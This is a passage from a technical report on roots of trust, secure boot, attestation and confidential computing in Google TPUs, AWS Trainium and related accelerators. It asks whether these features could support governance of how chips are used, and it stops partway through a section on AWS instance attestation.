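# Security hardware in Google TPUs, AWS Trainium and other non-Nvidia AI accelerators

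## Roots of trust, secure boot, attestation and confidential computing on AI chips

AI accelerators are chips built mainly for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known. Others include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct, Huawei's Ascend, and chips from the smaller firms Cerebras and Groq. Accelerators mostly sit in data centres, where the user and the operator often don't know each other, and the chips' security hardware has developed to suit that arrangement. A cloud customer wants evidence that the machine is genuine, that nobody has swapped its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device), and that the cloud company's staff cannot read the customer's data.

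People who work on AI governance are interested in the same hardware for another reason. If a chip can prove remotely what it is and what it runs, a regulator or an exporting government might use that proof to check or restrict what the chip's owner does with it. Whether existing chips could support this without a redesign depends on details that vary by vendor, and on whom the security features protect and against whom.

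### The parts of an accelerator server

An accelerator depends on a host CPU, an ordinary processor that runs the operating system and sends the accelerator work over PCIe, the standard link for devices inside a server. The accelerator has its own firmware and its own memory, which holds the model and the data in use. A network card connects the server to other servers. Cloud servers usually also run a hypervisor, software that divides one machine into several virtual machines, and a customer (the tenant) rents one or more of these.

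The motherboard carries a second, much smaller computer called the baseboard management controller. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how technicians can use it to update firmware, control the power and take an inventory of the GPUs over a separate network interface. Anyone who can log in to this controller has control over the machine that the main operating system cannot detect. Normally that is the operator, the party that runs the machine, which may or may not be the chip's owner or maker.

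### One start-up, from fuse to verdict

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for building into data-centre chips, and it makes a convenient specimen because its logic design and firmware are public. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, which an open-hardware project of the Linux Foundation maintains, a start-up goes roughly like this:

1. The story begins at the factory, where the manufacturer burns a random secret into fuses, bits on the chip that accept writing only once. The fuses hold the secret in scrambled form. At power-on the hardware unscrambles it, derives an identity key from it and wipes the plain copy. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the public half of the identity key, with an expiry date of 31 December 9999.
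2. A small isolated processor on the chip runs its first code from read-only memory, which nobody can alter after manufacture. This processor, its keys and its first code form the root of trust: the small piece of hardware that serves as the reference for every later check.
3. The first code loads the next piece of firmware and checks its signature. The fuses hold hashes (short fingerprints) of the vendor's public keys, and firmware without a matching signature does not run. This is secure boot. The chip also refuses earlier firmware versions that the vendor no longer authorises, even though their signatures are valid. That is rollback protection, and it exists because old versions have known flaws.
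4. Before the new firmware runs, the first code computes its hash and stores it. Each stage then does the same for the stage after it. A start-up process that records hashes for later reporting, without necessarily refusing anything, is a measured boot. The record also covers configuration, such as whether someone has unlocked the debugging port.
5. An outside party sends a challenge, usually with a fresh random number in it so that nobody can answer with an old recording. The chip returns its measurements and signs them with a key that traces back to the fused secret. This signed statement about the device's identity and software is an attestation.
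6. A verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the manufacturer and compares the measurements with a list of known-good values. Then somebody acts on the result, for instance by sending the chip a decryption key.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document from the internet standards body IETF, provides the usual names for the parties in the last two steps. The "attester" produces evidence, the "verifier" appraises it, and the "relying party" decides what to do. The chip itself enforces nothing in step 6, so a bad report has consequences only if the relying party holds something that the machine's operator wants.

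### Each feature without the others

These mechanisms often ship together, but a chip can have one without the others. A chip with only secure boot blocks unsigned firmware but cannot prove this to outsiders, who have to trust the operator. Measured boot alone does not stop tampered firmware from running, but it lets the chip report the tampering afterwards.

Caliptra's "passive" mode comes close to the second case. The block authenticates its own firmware, but for the rest of the chip it mostly stores hashes from other components, and the chip's designer has to arrange any refusal. The CHIPS Alliance specification lists false measurements from the surrounding chip as a threat. Before its main firmware starts, Caliptra can store at most eight measurements, and a chip that needs more has to switch attestation off until the next cold reset rather than attest with measurements missing.

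Without rollback protection, secure boot accepts old firmware with known vulnerabilities, because the firmware's signature is still valid. Caliptra includes a fuse that disables the rollback check, but the attested measurements include the fuse's state, so a verifier can tell whether the check is disabled.

Confidential computing protects data while it is in use by processing it inside an attested trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine, including its administrator, should be unable to read or alter. Confidential computing needs attestation because tenants otherwise cannot check the isolation they were promised. Attestation can also be used without confidential computing. Caliptra, for example, signs reports about firmware, but its required scope does not include encrypting the bulk data that passes through the chip.

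### DICE, SPDM, TDISP and the CPU's trusted environment

DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a standard that derives a device's keys from a hardware secret and the firmware it booted. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives the basic recipe: combine the device's unique secret with a hash of the first measured code, and the result is a "compound device identifier", or CDI. Caliptra repeats the trick layer by layer. For its first changeable firmware the derivation is

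CDI(firmware) = HMAC( CDI(device), hash of firmware + security state )

where HMAC is a keyed hash that nobody can practically run backwards. The chip turns each CDI into a signing key, and each layer's key certifies the next. Change one byte of the firmware and the key changes with it, so modified firmware cannot sign as the original. There is one exception to keep in mind. As the Trusted Computing Group points out, updates to the engine that performs the computation leave no trace in the CDI, and a verifier simply has to trust them.

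SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is a standard that lets one component request another's identity and firmware measurements, and can also set up an encrypted channel between them. When Nvidia's driver starts in a confidential virtual machine, it opens an SPDM session with the GPU's firmware. The driver and firmware establish a shared key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method for creating a shared secret over a channel that others can read.

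TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, is a standard for admitting a device such as an accelerator into a virtual machine's trusted environment. AMD describes it as an open protocol from the members of PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCIe, and calls its own implementation SEV-TIO. The older workaround is a "bounce buffer", used because the accelerator isn't allowed to access the virtual machine's protected memory. The sender encrypts the data and puts them in a shared area of host memory, which anyone on the machine can read, and the receiver fetches and decrypts them. TDISP and a companion standard for encrypting the link make this buffer unnecessary. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the CPU and the accelerator must both support TDISP, and any switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through.

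Caliptra began at the Open Compute Project, where data-centre companies share hardware designs. According to a presentation at Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, Microsoft, Google, AMD and Nvidia were founding partners, and the open-source release came in October 2022. The CHIPS Alliance lists CPUs, GPUs and TPUs among Caliptra's targets. A company's status as a founding partner does not show that any particular one of its chips contains Caliptra.

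The two common trusted environments on CPUs, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, isolate a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor and encrypt its memory. They predate the accelerator versions. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), early confidential computing covered only the CPU and its memory, and the growth of large language models then moved more of the data and computation onto GPUs.

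In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS examined Intel's attestation process on Google Cloud. The virtual machine first produces a local report, which is useless outside the machine. A separate enclave then turns the report into a signed "quote", and Intel's certificates authenticate the signing key. CENSUS found that the process worked as documented. It also found that Intel can re-sign attestation keys because it holds the certifying private key, so a careful client should check the measurements itself instead of relying on a service's result. A proposal hosted by the CNCF, a cloud software foundation, addresses the same dependence by adding a TPM, a separate standard security chip, as a second root of trust alongside the CPU vendor's. The proposal's developers report that a version is in production on one platform, Hygon CSV,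 and that AMD and Intel support is still in development.

### Three places for the root of trust

The root of trust for an accelerator can sit on the accelerator die, on the board beside it, or in the surrounding server.

A root of trust on the die, such as Caliptra, can attest for the chip directly and travels with it. A root of trust on the board is a separate security chip that checks the accelerator's firmware from outside, over exposed wiring. The CHIPS Alliance specification says that an adversary with reasonable skill and physical access can bypass a separate chip's checks by inserting a device into the wires between it and the memory that holds the firmware. It says an embedded root is much harder to attack.

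In the third arrangement, the accelerator may have no attestable identity of its own. The host CPU, the network card or a dedicated controller attests to the server, and a verifier infers that the accelerators inside are the expected ones. That inference may be good enough for a tenant renting a whole server from a large cloud company. It is weaker for anyone who wants to track an individual chip, because the server's attestation no longer covers an accelerator that has been removed. Google's Titan security chips raise this issue because they are separate from the accelerator, although Google's involvement in Caliptra suggests a move towards putting the root of trust on the accelerator die.

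### Nvidia as the point of comparison

Nvidia documents nearly all of these features on the accelerator itself. It supports confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. The root of trust is on the die, and secure boot accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Each GPU also has a private signing key, fused at manufacture, which no software or firmware can read, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Before a workload receives any secrets, Nvidia's attestation service compares the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements with reference values, typically once, at start-up. Protection between GPUs has improved with each generation. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted, Blackwell encrypts it for up to eight GPUs, and for Rubin Nvidia advertises a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia advertises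 "up to 98%" of the speed of an unprotected system. In its own test of a Qwen model on a Blackwell Ultra server, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5% depending on the load, which is still a small loss. Independent testing is more limited, but CENSUS tested H100 GPUs alongside Intel CPUs and complained of firmware trust anchors that outsiders cannot verify.

### Protecting a tenant and binding an owner

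These cloud security features are meant to protect a tenant's data from outsiders and from the operator. An Anthropic paper on confidential inference identifies three parties to a typical job: the model owner, the data owner and the computing service provider. Each has something to hide from another party and a reason to want the protection enabled.

Governance has a different aim, because it has to bind the operator or owner, who may want the protection off. The functions under discussion are these:

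- Proof of identity shows an outside party which chip it is dealing with, and that the chip is genuine.
- Proof of location shows where the chip is, at least to within a country or region.
- Licensing makes the chip's continued operation, or its full speed, depend on a permit that an outside party issues and can decline to renew.
- Usage reporting tells an outside party how much the chip has computed, or what it ran.

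Suppose a hospital rents Nvidia GPUs from a cloud company. The hospital insists on confidential mode and checks the attestation report before sending patient records. The feature works for the hospital because the company's administrators cannot read the records through their normal tools.

Now suppose a regulator wants to know whether the same company trains a large model of its own on the same rack at weekends. The company can leave confidential mode off, since the operator sets the mode through Nvidia's management software. It can also ignore the regulator's request for an attestation report, because its training run doesn't need any secret that the regulator holds. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges that the operator can cut the power, block the network or refuse to launch the protected machine, and that the design doesn't defend against any of these.

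Turning on confidential mode would, if anything, make the regulator's job harder, because the company would be its own tenant and the hardware would shield its work from outsiders. Full confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a tenant is doing. A usage report would depend on roughly the same inference. In the "bare-metal" form of the product, where a customer controls the whole host, Nvidia's documentation places the infrastructure owner outside the trust boundary but lists the customer's own software and administrators as trusted. If the regulator is worried about the customer, that boundary doesn't help.

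The same mechanisms do constrain a hardware owner in a narrow case. Nvidia publishes a design that lets an AI company deploy its model on a customer's own machines without giving up control of the model. The customer should not be able to read the weights, because the AI company releases the decryption key only to an environment that passes attestation. The AI company's control comes from holding that key. An owner who trains and runs its own model needs no such key, so a regulator would have to find or create something else to withhold.

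Secure boot also partly restricts what a chip's owner can do. If a chip accepts only vendor-signed firmware, its owner cannot rewrite that firmware to remove a function. It is harder for the vendor to add a function after the sale. Caliptra's firmware carries the owner's signature as well as the vendor's so that owners can control which updates their devices accept, and an owner could use that control to refuse an update that would report on them. The CHIPS Alliance specification also states that a physical adversary can "trivially nullify" any update mechanism, wherever it is located.

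An uncooperative owner would be that adversary, able to work on the chip in a lab for as long as it wanted. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one company's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. The designers claim much less. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, and Nvidia's excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

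## Google TPUs and a root of trust held by the operator

Google has mostly kept its TPUs, whereas Nvidia sells its accelerators to other companies, which want some way to check what they bought. Google designs the chip, signs the firmware, runs the data centre and rents out computing time, so the security hardware around a TPU produces evidence mainly for Google's own systems. An outsider who wants to know what a TPU is running usually has to trust what Google says. This has started to change. In 2025 Google paid a security firm to review a private AI service that runs on TPUs, and in November 2026 it announced a confidential TPU system that some customers will be able to install on their own premises.

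### Titan, on the wires to the boot firmware

Titan is a small security chip that Google puts on servers, network equipment and other data-centre devices. The first designs date from 2014. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025), a Titan might protect a CPU, a baseboard management controller or a machine-learning accelerator. It sits on the board beside the chip it protects.

Its position does most of the work. A processor's first instructions come from a flash memory chip on the board, and Titan sits on the wires between the two. The start-up then goes as follows:

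1. At power-on, Titan holds the processor in reset while it runs its own unchangeable code and tests its own memory.
2. That code checks the signature on Titan's firmware and mixes the firmware's identity into Titan's keys. This is the DICE idea, although the first Titans predate the standard and use a design of Google's own.
3. Titan's firmware reads the processor's boot firmware and checks its signature. The processor cannot reach the flash chip until the check succeeds.
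4. Titan releases the processor. Later boot stages can send their measurements to Titan for the record.

This combines secure boot with measured boot, and Google can identify the software on a machine from the first instruction. Titan checks signatures again whenever someone tries to write new firmware to the flash chip. The key that signs Titan's own firmware is stored in an offline hardware security module (a tamper-resistant box for keys), and several people have to agree before anyone can use the key.

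Each Titan firmware image also carries a security version number, which Google raises when it fixes a vulnerability. Google's network can reliably identify which version a Titan runs, even if an earlier version had flaws, so Google can recover its fleet after a bug in the root of trust. Google can also revoke firmware versions for the rest of the machine, and Titan then blocks their installation. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) presents this as a defence against attackers who push old, vulnerable firmware and against engineers who accidentally reinstall a buggy version.

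Each Titan chip gets its identity at the factory, where it generates a random secret, burns it into its own fuses and derives a key pair from it. Because the chip does this itself, the factory equipment never has access to the secret. A second Titan chip, which Google calls a Scribe, collects the public key, signs a record of it and sends the record to a registry at Google. This all happens in a closed room with no people inside. The Scribe is covered in epoxy and keeps its signing key only in memory that loses its contents without power, so a thief who took it from the room would not get the key. When a server joins Google's network, Google's systems look up its Titan chip in the registry.

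That registry is close to a good starting point for a governance scheme, because it has one unforgeable public key per machine across a very large fleet. But Google owns it, and Google Cloud describes no way for an outsider to query it.

If a technician replaces a server's flash chip with one that holds malicious firmware, Titan measures the new contents and reports the measurement to Google's control plane, the software that manages the fleet. The control plane then keeps the machine away from production work, and the machine gets no access to the credentials inside Titan. In the IETF's terms, Titan is the attester, and Google's control plane is both the verifier and the relying party. This exclusion works because a server that cannot join Google's network is of little use to anyone at Google.

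It is also a penalty that Google imposes on its own machines. Google Cloud lists the attackers that the architecture is meant to stop: rogue insiders with physical access, rogue insiders with login access, and external attackers who have gained a foothold. The list does not include Google itself. A regulator worried about what Google trains on its TPUs would be relying on hardware checks that all depend on trusting Google.

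### Caliptra, and the question of which TPUs have it

Google Cloud concedes that Titan's position on the board exposes its wiring to tampering. Google's stated principle is therefore to treat the silicon package as the security perimeter and to distrust every connector, circuit board and cable outside it.

Google uses Caliptra as the root of trust inside the chip package. Google's control plane admits a machine to production only if Caliptra's signed measurements match the expected hardware and software. Google lists CPUs, GPUs and TPUs as the kinds of chip whose firmware Caliptra covers.

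This description dates from September 2024 and names no TPU generation. In January 2025 Google Cloud wrote that newer Titan integrations use integrated roots of trust to defeat devices inserted into the wiring, but it did not name a product. In November 2025 Google wrote that it had extended the Titanium architecture to TPU hardware from the sixth generation, Trillium, onwards. It named Titan as the anchor and did not mention Caliptra. The record therefore supports Titan-based protection for Trillium. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists both Trillium and its successor, Ironwood, as generally available. Both may well have Caliptra on the die, but this is undocumented.

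The difference matters mainly for tracking individual TPUs, since Titan's identity stays with the board.

### A request through Private AI Compute

Google's most detailed public account of TPU security covers Private AI Compute, a service it described in November 2025. Phones send the service requests that need a larger model than the phone can run, and Gemini models running on TPUs answer them. Google promises that nobody except the user, not even Google, can see the data.

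Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) outlines the system. Google also hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to review it, and Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, explain more of the machinery. Put together, a request travels like this:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous token from a separate server, which checks that the device is genuine and has not sent too many requests. The cryptography prevents Google from later linking the token to the device that asked for it. The request then passes through relays at Cloudflare and Fastly, two network companies, which hide the phone's internet address.
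2. The phone opens an encrypted connection to a front-end server inside a virtual machine that AMD's SEV-SNP protects. The phone's software already contains the public key for this service. A Google system called Keystore holds the private half, and uses it for the front end only if the front end shows an authorisation token. The token comes from Borg Prime, which orchestrates every task on Google's network. Borg Prime issues it after checking the front end's attestation report.
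3. The front end forwards the request to another service in an AMD trusted environment, which chooses a TPU machine. At each connection both sides check the other's credentials. Google issues these only to workloads whose attestation matches its internal reference values.
4. The TPU machine runs the model on the decrypted request.
5. The answer passes through a safety filter, also in an AMD trusted environment, and back to the phone. The system discards the user's data when the session ends.

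Google says the CPU workloads in this chain run in a hardware TEE, whereas it describes the TPUs as a "hardened TPU platform" with "privacy and security properties comparable to a typical TEE". The specific measure it names is that nobody can get a shell on the TPU machines, meaning a command line from which an administrator could run arbitrary programs. It also says that only attested workloads run there and that the machines resist physical removal of data.

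Removing the shell protects the user as long as the authorised software does what Google intends and nobody authorises something else. A TEE in the usual sense is supposed to protect the user even from the party that controls the rest of the machine. Google doesn't explain what, if anything, would isolate a TPU from a hostile operator, or whether the TPU's own memory is encrypted.

Attestation of the TPU machines depends on Titan. Measurements run from the first changeable code up to the operating system, and each machine authenticates itself with keys that were provisioned at the factory and bound to its Titan chip. When the check succeeds, Google gives the server a secret key, and clients talk only to servers that can show they control it. Google calls this attestation "internal-facing", and the TPU's evidence does go to Google rather than to the phone. The phone trusts the front end because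 of the key in the phone's own software, and trusts the TPU because the front end does.

Before an application binary (a finished program) starts serving requests, Google publishes its hash in a public ledger. This makes quiet changes riskier, because a program missing from the ledger would be evidence of a broken promise. Outsiders can't tell from a hash what the program does, so somebody has to inspect the program itself, which Google allowed its hired auditors to do. Outsiders also need proof that the listed program is the one running, but the attestation that provides it stays inside Google.

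Google said in the same document that future releases would let experts inspect the attestation evidence from both client and server and confirm that it contains only approved binaries that third parties can examine, but it gave no date. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* refers to a September technical brief that still includes the phrase about a typical TEE, but does not report that such inspections have begun. For now, outside inspection is best treated as announced but not yet available.

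### What NCC Group reviewed and concluded

Ten consultants, working remotely, spent 100 person-days on the review over several months of 2025. They spent 21 of those days on the overall architecture, 20 on cryptography and attestation, 44 on selected components such as the front end and the relay, and 15 on the public report.

The architecture review included the TPU platform, but the list of components for detailed examination did not, so the reviewers considered how the hardened platform fits into the design without taking apart the hardware or testing Titan on it. The AMD platform and the phone apps were entirely out of scope. The reviewers checked how the servers use ALTS, Google's protocol for encrypted connections between its own machines, but did not check the ALTS code.

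Anderson and colleagues also had to rely on Google on some points. They lacked permission to look at crash data directly, so Google's staff crashed the programs during a screen-share to show that no memory dump resulted. Google claimed in its documentation that only three programs handle raw user data, but they could not feasibly check every other program to verify this. They judged the rules on administrator access reasonable, but did not examine how Google implements them.

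The reviewers found several flaws, none of them dramatic. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use the timing of traffic through the relay to work out who sent a request, though the reviewers rated this hard to exploit. Two other flaws could let an attacker overload parts of the system. In a side note, the reviewers pointed out that a function in the open-source session library returns success even when no attestation result has succeeded. This should not happen in normal use, but they called the function "a bit fragile" and suggested that it should fail instead.

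Anderson and colleagues' more important conclusion is that the design should prevent a malicious insider, even one with full control of the hypervisor on many servers, from getting at user data. Data could reach outsiders only "if Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They write that Google could do this by having Borg Prime issue false authorisation tokens to a modified front end, which would send a copy of each request elsewhere. The user's only remaining protection would then be the hidden IP address, which would make it hard to pick out a particular person.

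They regard this power as unavoidable because a model has to run on a physical chip that has access to the data it computes on, so whoever designs the chip could build in a hidden channel. In principle, two known methods avoid this. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stay encrypted, and multi-party computation splits the work among several providers so that none of them sees the whole. Both work for small jobs such as making a digital signature, but modern AI inference needs millions to billions of times more computation. For the foreseeable future, the user therefore has to trust the hardware's maker, which in this system is Google.

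The argument holds for the chip itself but is weaker for Borg Prime. A user must trust whoever designs the TPU, but a different company could check the attestation. If an outside verifier held part of that role, issuing false tokens would require two organisations to cooperate. The reviewers defend the central gatekeeper on the practical grounds that it fits Google's existing security procedures and that they knew of no commercially reasonable protection Google had left out. A regulator might reasonably weigh these grounds differently from a company that runs a consumer service.

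The review is useful for governance mainly because it states plainly who is in control. The service gives strong protection against individual employees but does not limit what the company itself can do.

### TPU 8tx: the same chip with a different host

Private AI Compute is Google's own service, and customers who rent TPUs have not had an equivalent. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that, according to Google's documentation, customers cannot attach TPUs to Confidential VMs, the virtual machines with a hardware TEE that Google rents out. Google Cloud already offered confidential Nvidia GPUs. When Apple announced in June 2026 that Private Cloud Compute, its private AI service for phones and computers, would run on Google Cloud, the accelerators were also Nvidia GPUs.

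On 9 November 2026 Google announced TPU 8tx, a system for "secure and confidential inference" aimed at governments and regulated companies. It is not available yet, and Google Cloud's product page labels all four eighth-generation systems "Coming soon", including the two that Google presented in April. According to TechRadar, the hardware site ServeTheHome linked the choice of processor to a 2027 qualification schedule, which may mean a wait of some months.

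The 8tx contains the same silicon as TPU 8t, the training chip from April. Hardwareluxx's *Google erweitert TPU-Portfolio* confirms that the chip's architecture has not changed. Google replaced its own Arm-based Axion host processors with AMD's fifth-generation EPYC and adopted the faster Boardfly network from TPU 8i, the chip for running finished models. In the announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026), Google explains that a new chip takes years to design and manufacture, whereas a new "system" rearranges the computing, networking and storage around an existing chip.

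Google has not explained why it chose AMD, but an obvious possible reason is that it already uses AMD's security hardware. Its Confidential VMs run only on AMD and Intel machines, and Private AI Compute uses AMD's trusted environments. AMD says Google's security experts have reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. Building the same thing on Axion would have meant starting again with hardware that has had much less scrutiny. Tom's Hardware interprets the 8tx as a product version of the Private AI Compute platform, which seems plausible, although Google has not confirmed it.

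AMD's press release is the best available account of which component protects what. It says the Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) features of the EPYC processor work "together with the TPU" to extend protection to the accelerators. The system verifies each accelerator's identity and security configuration before it gives it direct access to protected memory. Prompts, model weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the CPU's memory and in transit. AMD claims only "hardware isolation" for data that the TPU is processing.

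| Where the data are | Protection AMD claims | What provides it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory | Encryption | The EPYC processor | Which version of SEV |
| Between host and TPU | Encryption | Host and TPU together | The protocol, and where the TPU keeps its keys |
| Between TPUs | Possibly encryption; AMD writes "among the host and accelerators" | Presumably the TPUs | Whether the claim covers the Boardfly network |
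| Inside the TPU | Isolation during execution | Presumably the TPU | What enforces it, and whether the TPU's memory is encrypted |

The identity check resembles the one in TDISP, but the press release mentions neither TDISP nor AMD's SEV-TIO, so the 8tx may use Google's own method.

To pass the identity check, either the TPU or a chip beside it must hold a key and sign a statement about its configuration. The silicon is the same as in the 8t, so the 8t may already contain the necessary functions, which the Arm hosts did not use for this purpose. In that case, a large number of ordinary 8t chips could in principle support attestation with different equipment around them. Alternatively, a Titan on the board may do the signing while the TPU itself does little, and the evidence would then describe the board. Google has not published enough to show which is true, and the answer affects how much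 a governance scheme could get from TPUs without a redesign.

Google and AMD both call this the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. If they mean it literally, the hardened 2025 platform did not meet Google's standard for the term. They may only mean that this is the first such system customers can rent.

Infobae's *Google presentó un chip de IA que protege los datos confidenciales* (2026) reports that Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, told Network World that the complete system uses remote attestation to prove it is what it claims to be. He did not specify who receives the evidence. Tom's Hardware lists the details of customer attestation among the things missing from the launch, and Hardwareluxx says details of the encryption and isolation are missing too. AMD's processors produce signed reports that third parties can verify without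 Google, but the TPU half of the system may have no equivalent. If Google's servers check the TPU and pass on only the result, customers must still trust Google about the part of the machine where the model runs.

### TPUs in other companies' buildings

Until recently, Google's control of all these roles made little practical difference because it also owned the buildings where TPUs ran. But Lohmeyer told reporters that selected customers will be able to put the 8tx in their own data centres, according to a Data Center Knowledge report cited by TechRadar, and Oracle has said it will offer TPUs on its cloud. Google claims nearly 100 TPU customers, although most may only rent them.

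For a TPU in its own data centre, Google keeps the registry of Titan identities, signs the firmware, decides which old versions to revoke, compares the measurements with its reference values and issues the credentials that let the machine work. Google has not disclosed who will do each of these jobs for an 8tx in a customer's building.

Google will probably keep control of firmware signing. Titan's unchangeable code checks its firmware against a key that Google controls, and a customer could not replace that key without replacing the chips. Google will probably also keep control of the chips' identities, because every Titan is already in the registry when it leaves the factory. So a customer could own the machine and still be unable to sign firmware for it or give it a new identity. Control of signing is less clear if the 8t contains Caliptra, because Caliptra's firmware carries the owner's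 signature and Google hasn't said whether it or the buyer would count as the owner.

It is harder to settle who checks the evidence and what happens when a machine fails the check. Inside Google, a machine that fails gets no credentials and no work. That penalty is effective only if the machine needs Google's network, and there are two ways a machine could end up outside that network.

Google might continue to run the machines remotely, while the customer supplies the building and the electricity. This would fit Gartner analyst Chirag Dekate's description of TPUs as designed to be mostly managed by Google or by experts, quoted in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* in April 2026. Google could then refuse to start a machine if its firmware had been altered or its owner had broken an agreement. That would give Google more power over the owner than any regulator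 has over Google's own TPUs, because the company controlling startup would no longer be the company that owns the machine.

The customer might instead run the machines itself, perhaps because it is a government that wants no connection to Google. Somebody would then have to supply reference values and a verifier that work locally. The customer would be checking its own machines, as Google does today. An outside party could learn about them only if the customer chose to forward the evidence and Google had given that party the means to verify it.

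The same choice affects smaller details. The baseboard controllers on Google's own servers accept only encrypted, authenticated connections, and someone will have to hold the credentials for controllers installed outside Google's buildings. Google rents out some whole machines without a hypervisor. Between customers, it cuts the power, restarts the machine and verifies its measurements before anyone else can use it. A machine that belongs to one customer for years may never return to Google for this reset to a known state.

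The evidence for a machine's location is weaker still, because Google describes no way of measuring it. Google Cloud is adding regional information to its internal access systems so that a credential stolen from one region is less useful in another, but Google assigns this information to machines whose locations it already knows. For a machine on someone else's premises, such a label would be only as reliable as the delivery address.

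A TPU in a customer's building loses the guards and barriers of Google's data centres, which Google counts among Private AI Compute's protections against insiders. In its less secure edge data centres, Google already turns on memory encryption, even for machines without confidential computing. Lohmeyer has argued that the 8tx reduces the risk that whoever physically operates the machine can reach sensitive data, even in third-party facilities, according to the Taiwanese outlet INSIDE, which TechRadar also cites. The claim matters to a company that wants to put its model weights on hardware someone else runs. But it depends heavily on the AMD host, and researchers with physical access to the machine have attacked AMD's trusted environments.

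## AWS Trainium and attestation of the surrounding server

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out its own Trainium accelerators. Like Google, it has put most of the security it documents into the server around the chip. Google receives the results of the checks on its TPU machines, whereas some AWS customers can get a signed document about their Trainium machine and show it to anyone. The document describes the customer's virtual machine, which AWS calls an instance. It is much less clear what the document shows about the Trainium chips.

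### How the Nitro System divides the server

Ordinary cloud servers run the cloud company's management software on the same processor as customers' virtual machines, so the people who maintain that software might be able to access customers' data. In 2017 AWS launched the Nitro System, which moves management work onto separate hardware. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes its parts: the Nitro Cards, the Nitro Security Chip and the Nitro Hypervisor.

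The cards are small self-contained computers inside the server case. Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that also designs Trainium, makes their main chips. The cards handle networking, storage and management commands, and encrypt disks and network traffic. The encryption keys are unencrypted only in the cards' own memory, where neither AWS staff nor customers' code can access them.

The Nitro Controller card is the root of trust for the whole server. It starts from read-only code, which measures and verifies the next stage of firmware. Keys locked in a TPM decrypt the data needed to continue start-up only if the firmware is unchanged. Otherwise, the server goes out of service before any customer can use it.

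The Nitro Security Chip extends this control to the main board, where customers' workloads run. It holds the host CPU and the baseboard management controller in reset until the Nitro Controller has checked their firmware, much as Titan does in Google's servers. It then screens every attempt to write to the board's firmware storage. It also sits between the baseboard management controller and the CPU, so AWS can firewall the connection between them.

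The Nitro Hypervisor assigns accelerators to virtual machines. It has no shell, network stack or interactive login. If code in the hypervisor tries to initiate contact with the Nitro Cards, the cards reject the attempt and raise an alarm.

AWS can replace the running hypervisor and the main firmware on the cards without stopping customers' virtual machines. Each update must carry a valid signature. This lets AWS fix vulnerabilities quickly, but it also means the software underneath a customer's virtual machine can change while the machine is running.

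The Nitro Controller manages the firmware on the server's other components and checks "all other system firmware" before the CPU may start. AWS does not name Trainium there, but the controller probably has some control over Trainium's firmware, since it would be odd to leave out the most valuable chips in the server. AWS does not explain how the chip itself checks that firmware, or whether it would reject firmware from anyone else.

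### What AWS claims about data on Trainium

AWS claims on its confidential computing page that its operators have no mechanism "to access data that customers send to a machine learning (ML) accelerator or GPU". The claim covers Trainium and is based on Nitro's design, a contract and an outside review.

According to AWS, the design lets its staff act on a server only through a fixed set of logged commands, and none of these commands can reach customer data. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of slides from an AWS vice president, extends this claim to AI accelerators "by design". The layers of enforcement on the slide are Nitro's physical separation, the absence of a login, the contract and the audit logs, none of which is a mechanism inside an accelerator.

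The restriction on operator access is included in AWS's contract with customers, the AWS Service Terms, so customers have a legal claim if AWS breaks its promise. The contract gives them no way to detect a breach, and a regulator is not a party to it.

The outside review came in 2023 from NCC Group, the consultancy that later examined Google's Private AI Compute. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists the seven statements that NCC Group affirmed. They cover logging in to the server, administrative commands, stored data, network traffic and software deployment, but none mentions accelerators. NCC Group also looked for gaps in the design rather than attacking the hardware.

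According to one of the seven statements, servers run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, so no employee can put code on a server directly. As at Google, this restrains a rogue employee but not the company itself. AWS runs the deployment service and could approve a hypervisor that reads customers' memory.

AMD's SEV-SNP would address this worry, but no Trainium instance offers it, according to the China-region edition of AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 accelerated computing instances*. AWS does encrypt host memory on recent processors, including the Intel ones in its first two Trainium generations, but ordinary memory encryption mainly stops someone who probes or removes the memory modules. AWS has made the hypervisor very small and removed the means of logging in to it, but customers still have to trust it.

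### From machine image to decryption key

AWS treats protection from its own staff as one problem and protection from the customer's staff as another. Customers could already lock their own administrators out of an instance, but they could not prove that they had done so. In September 2025 AWS (2025) released EC2 instance attestation to fill that gap, "including instances with AI chips and GPUs". (EC2, or Elastic Compute Cloud, is the service that rents out the instances.)

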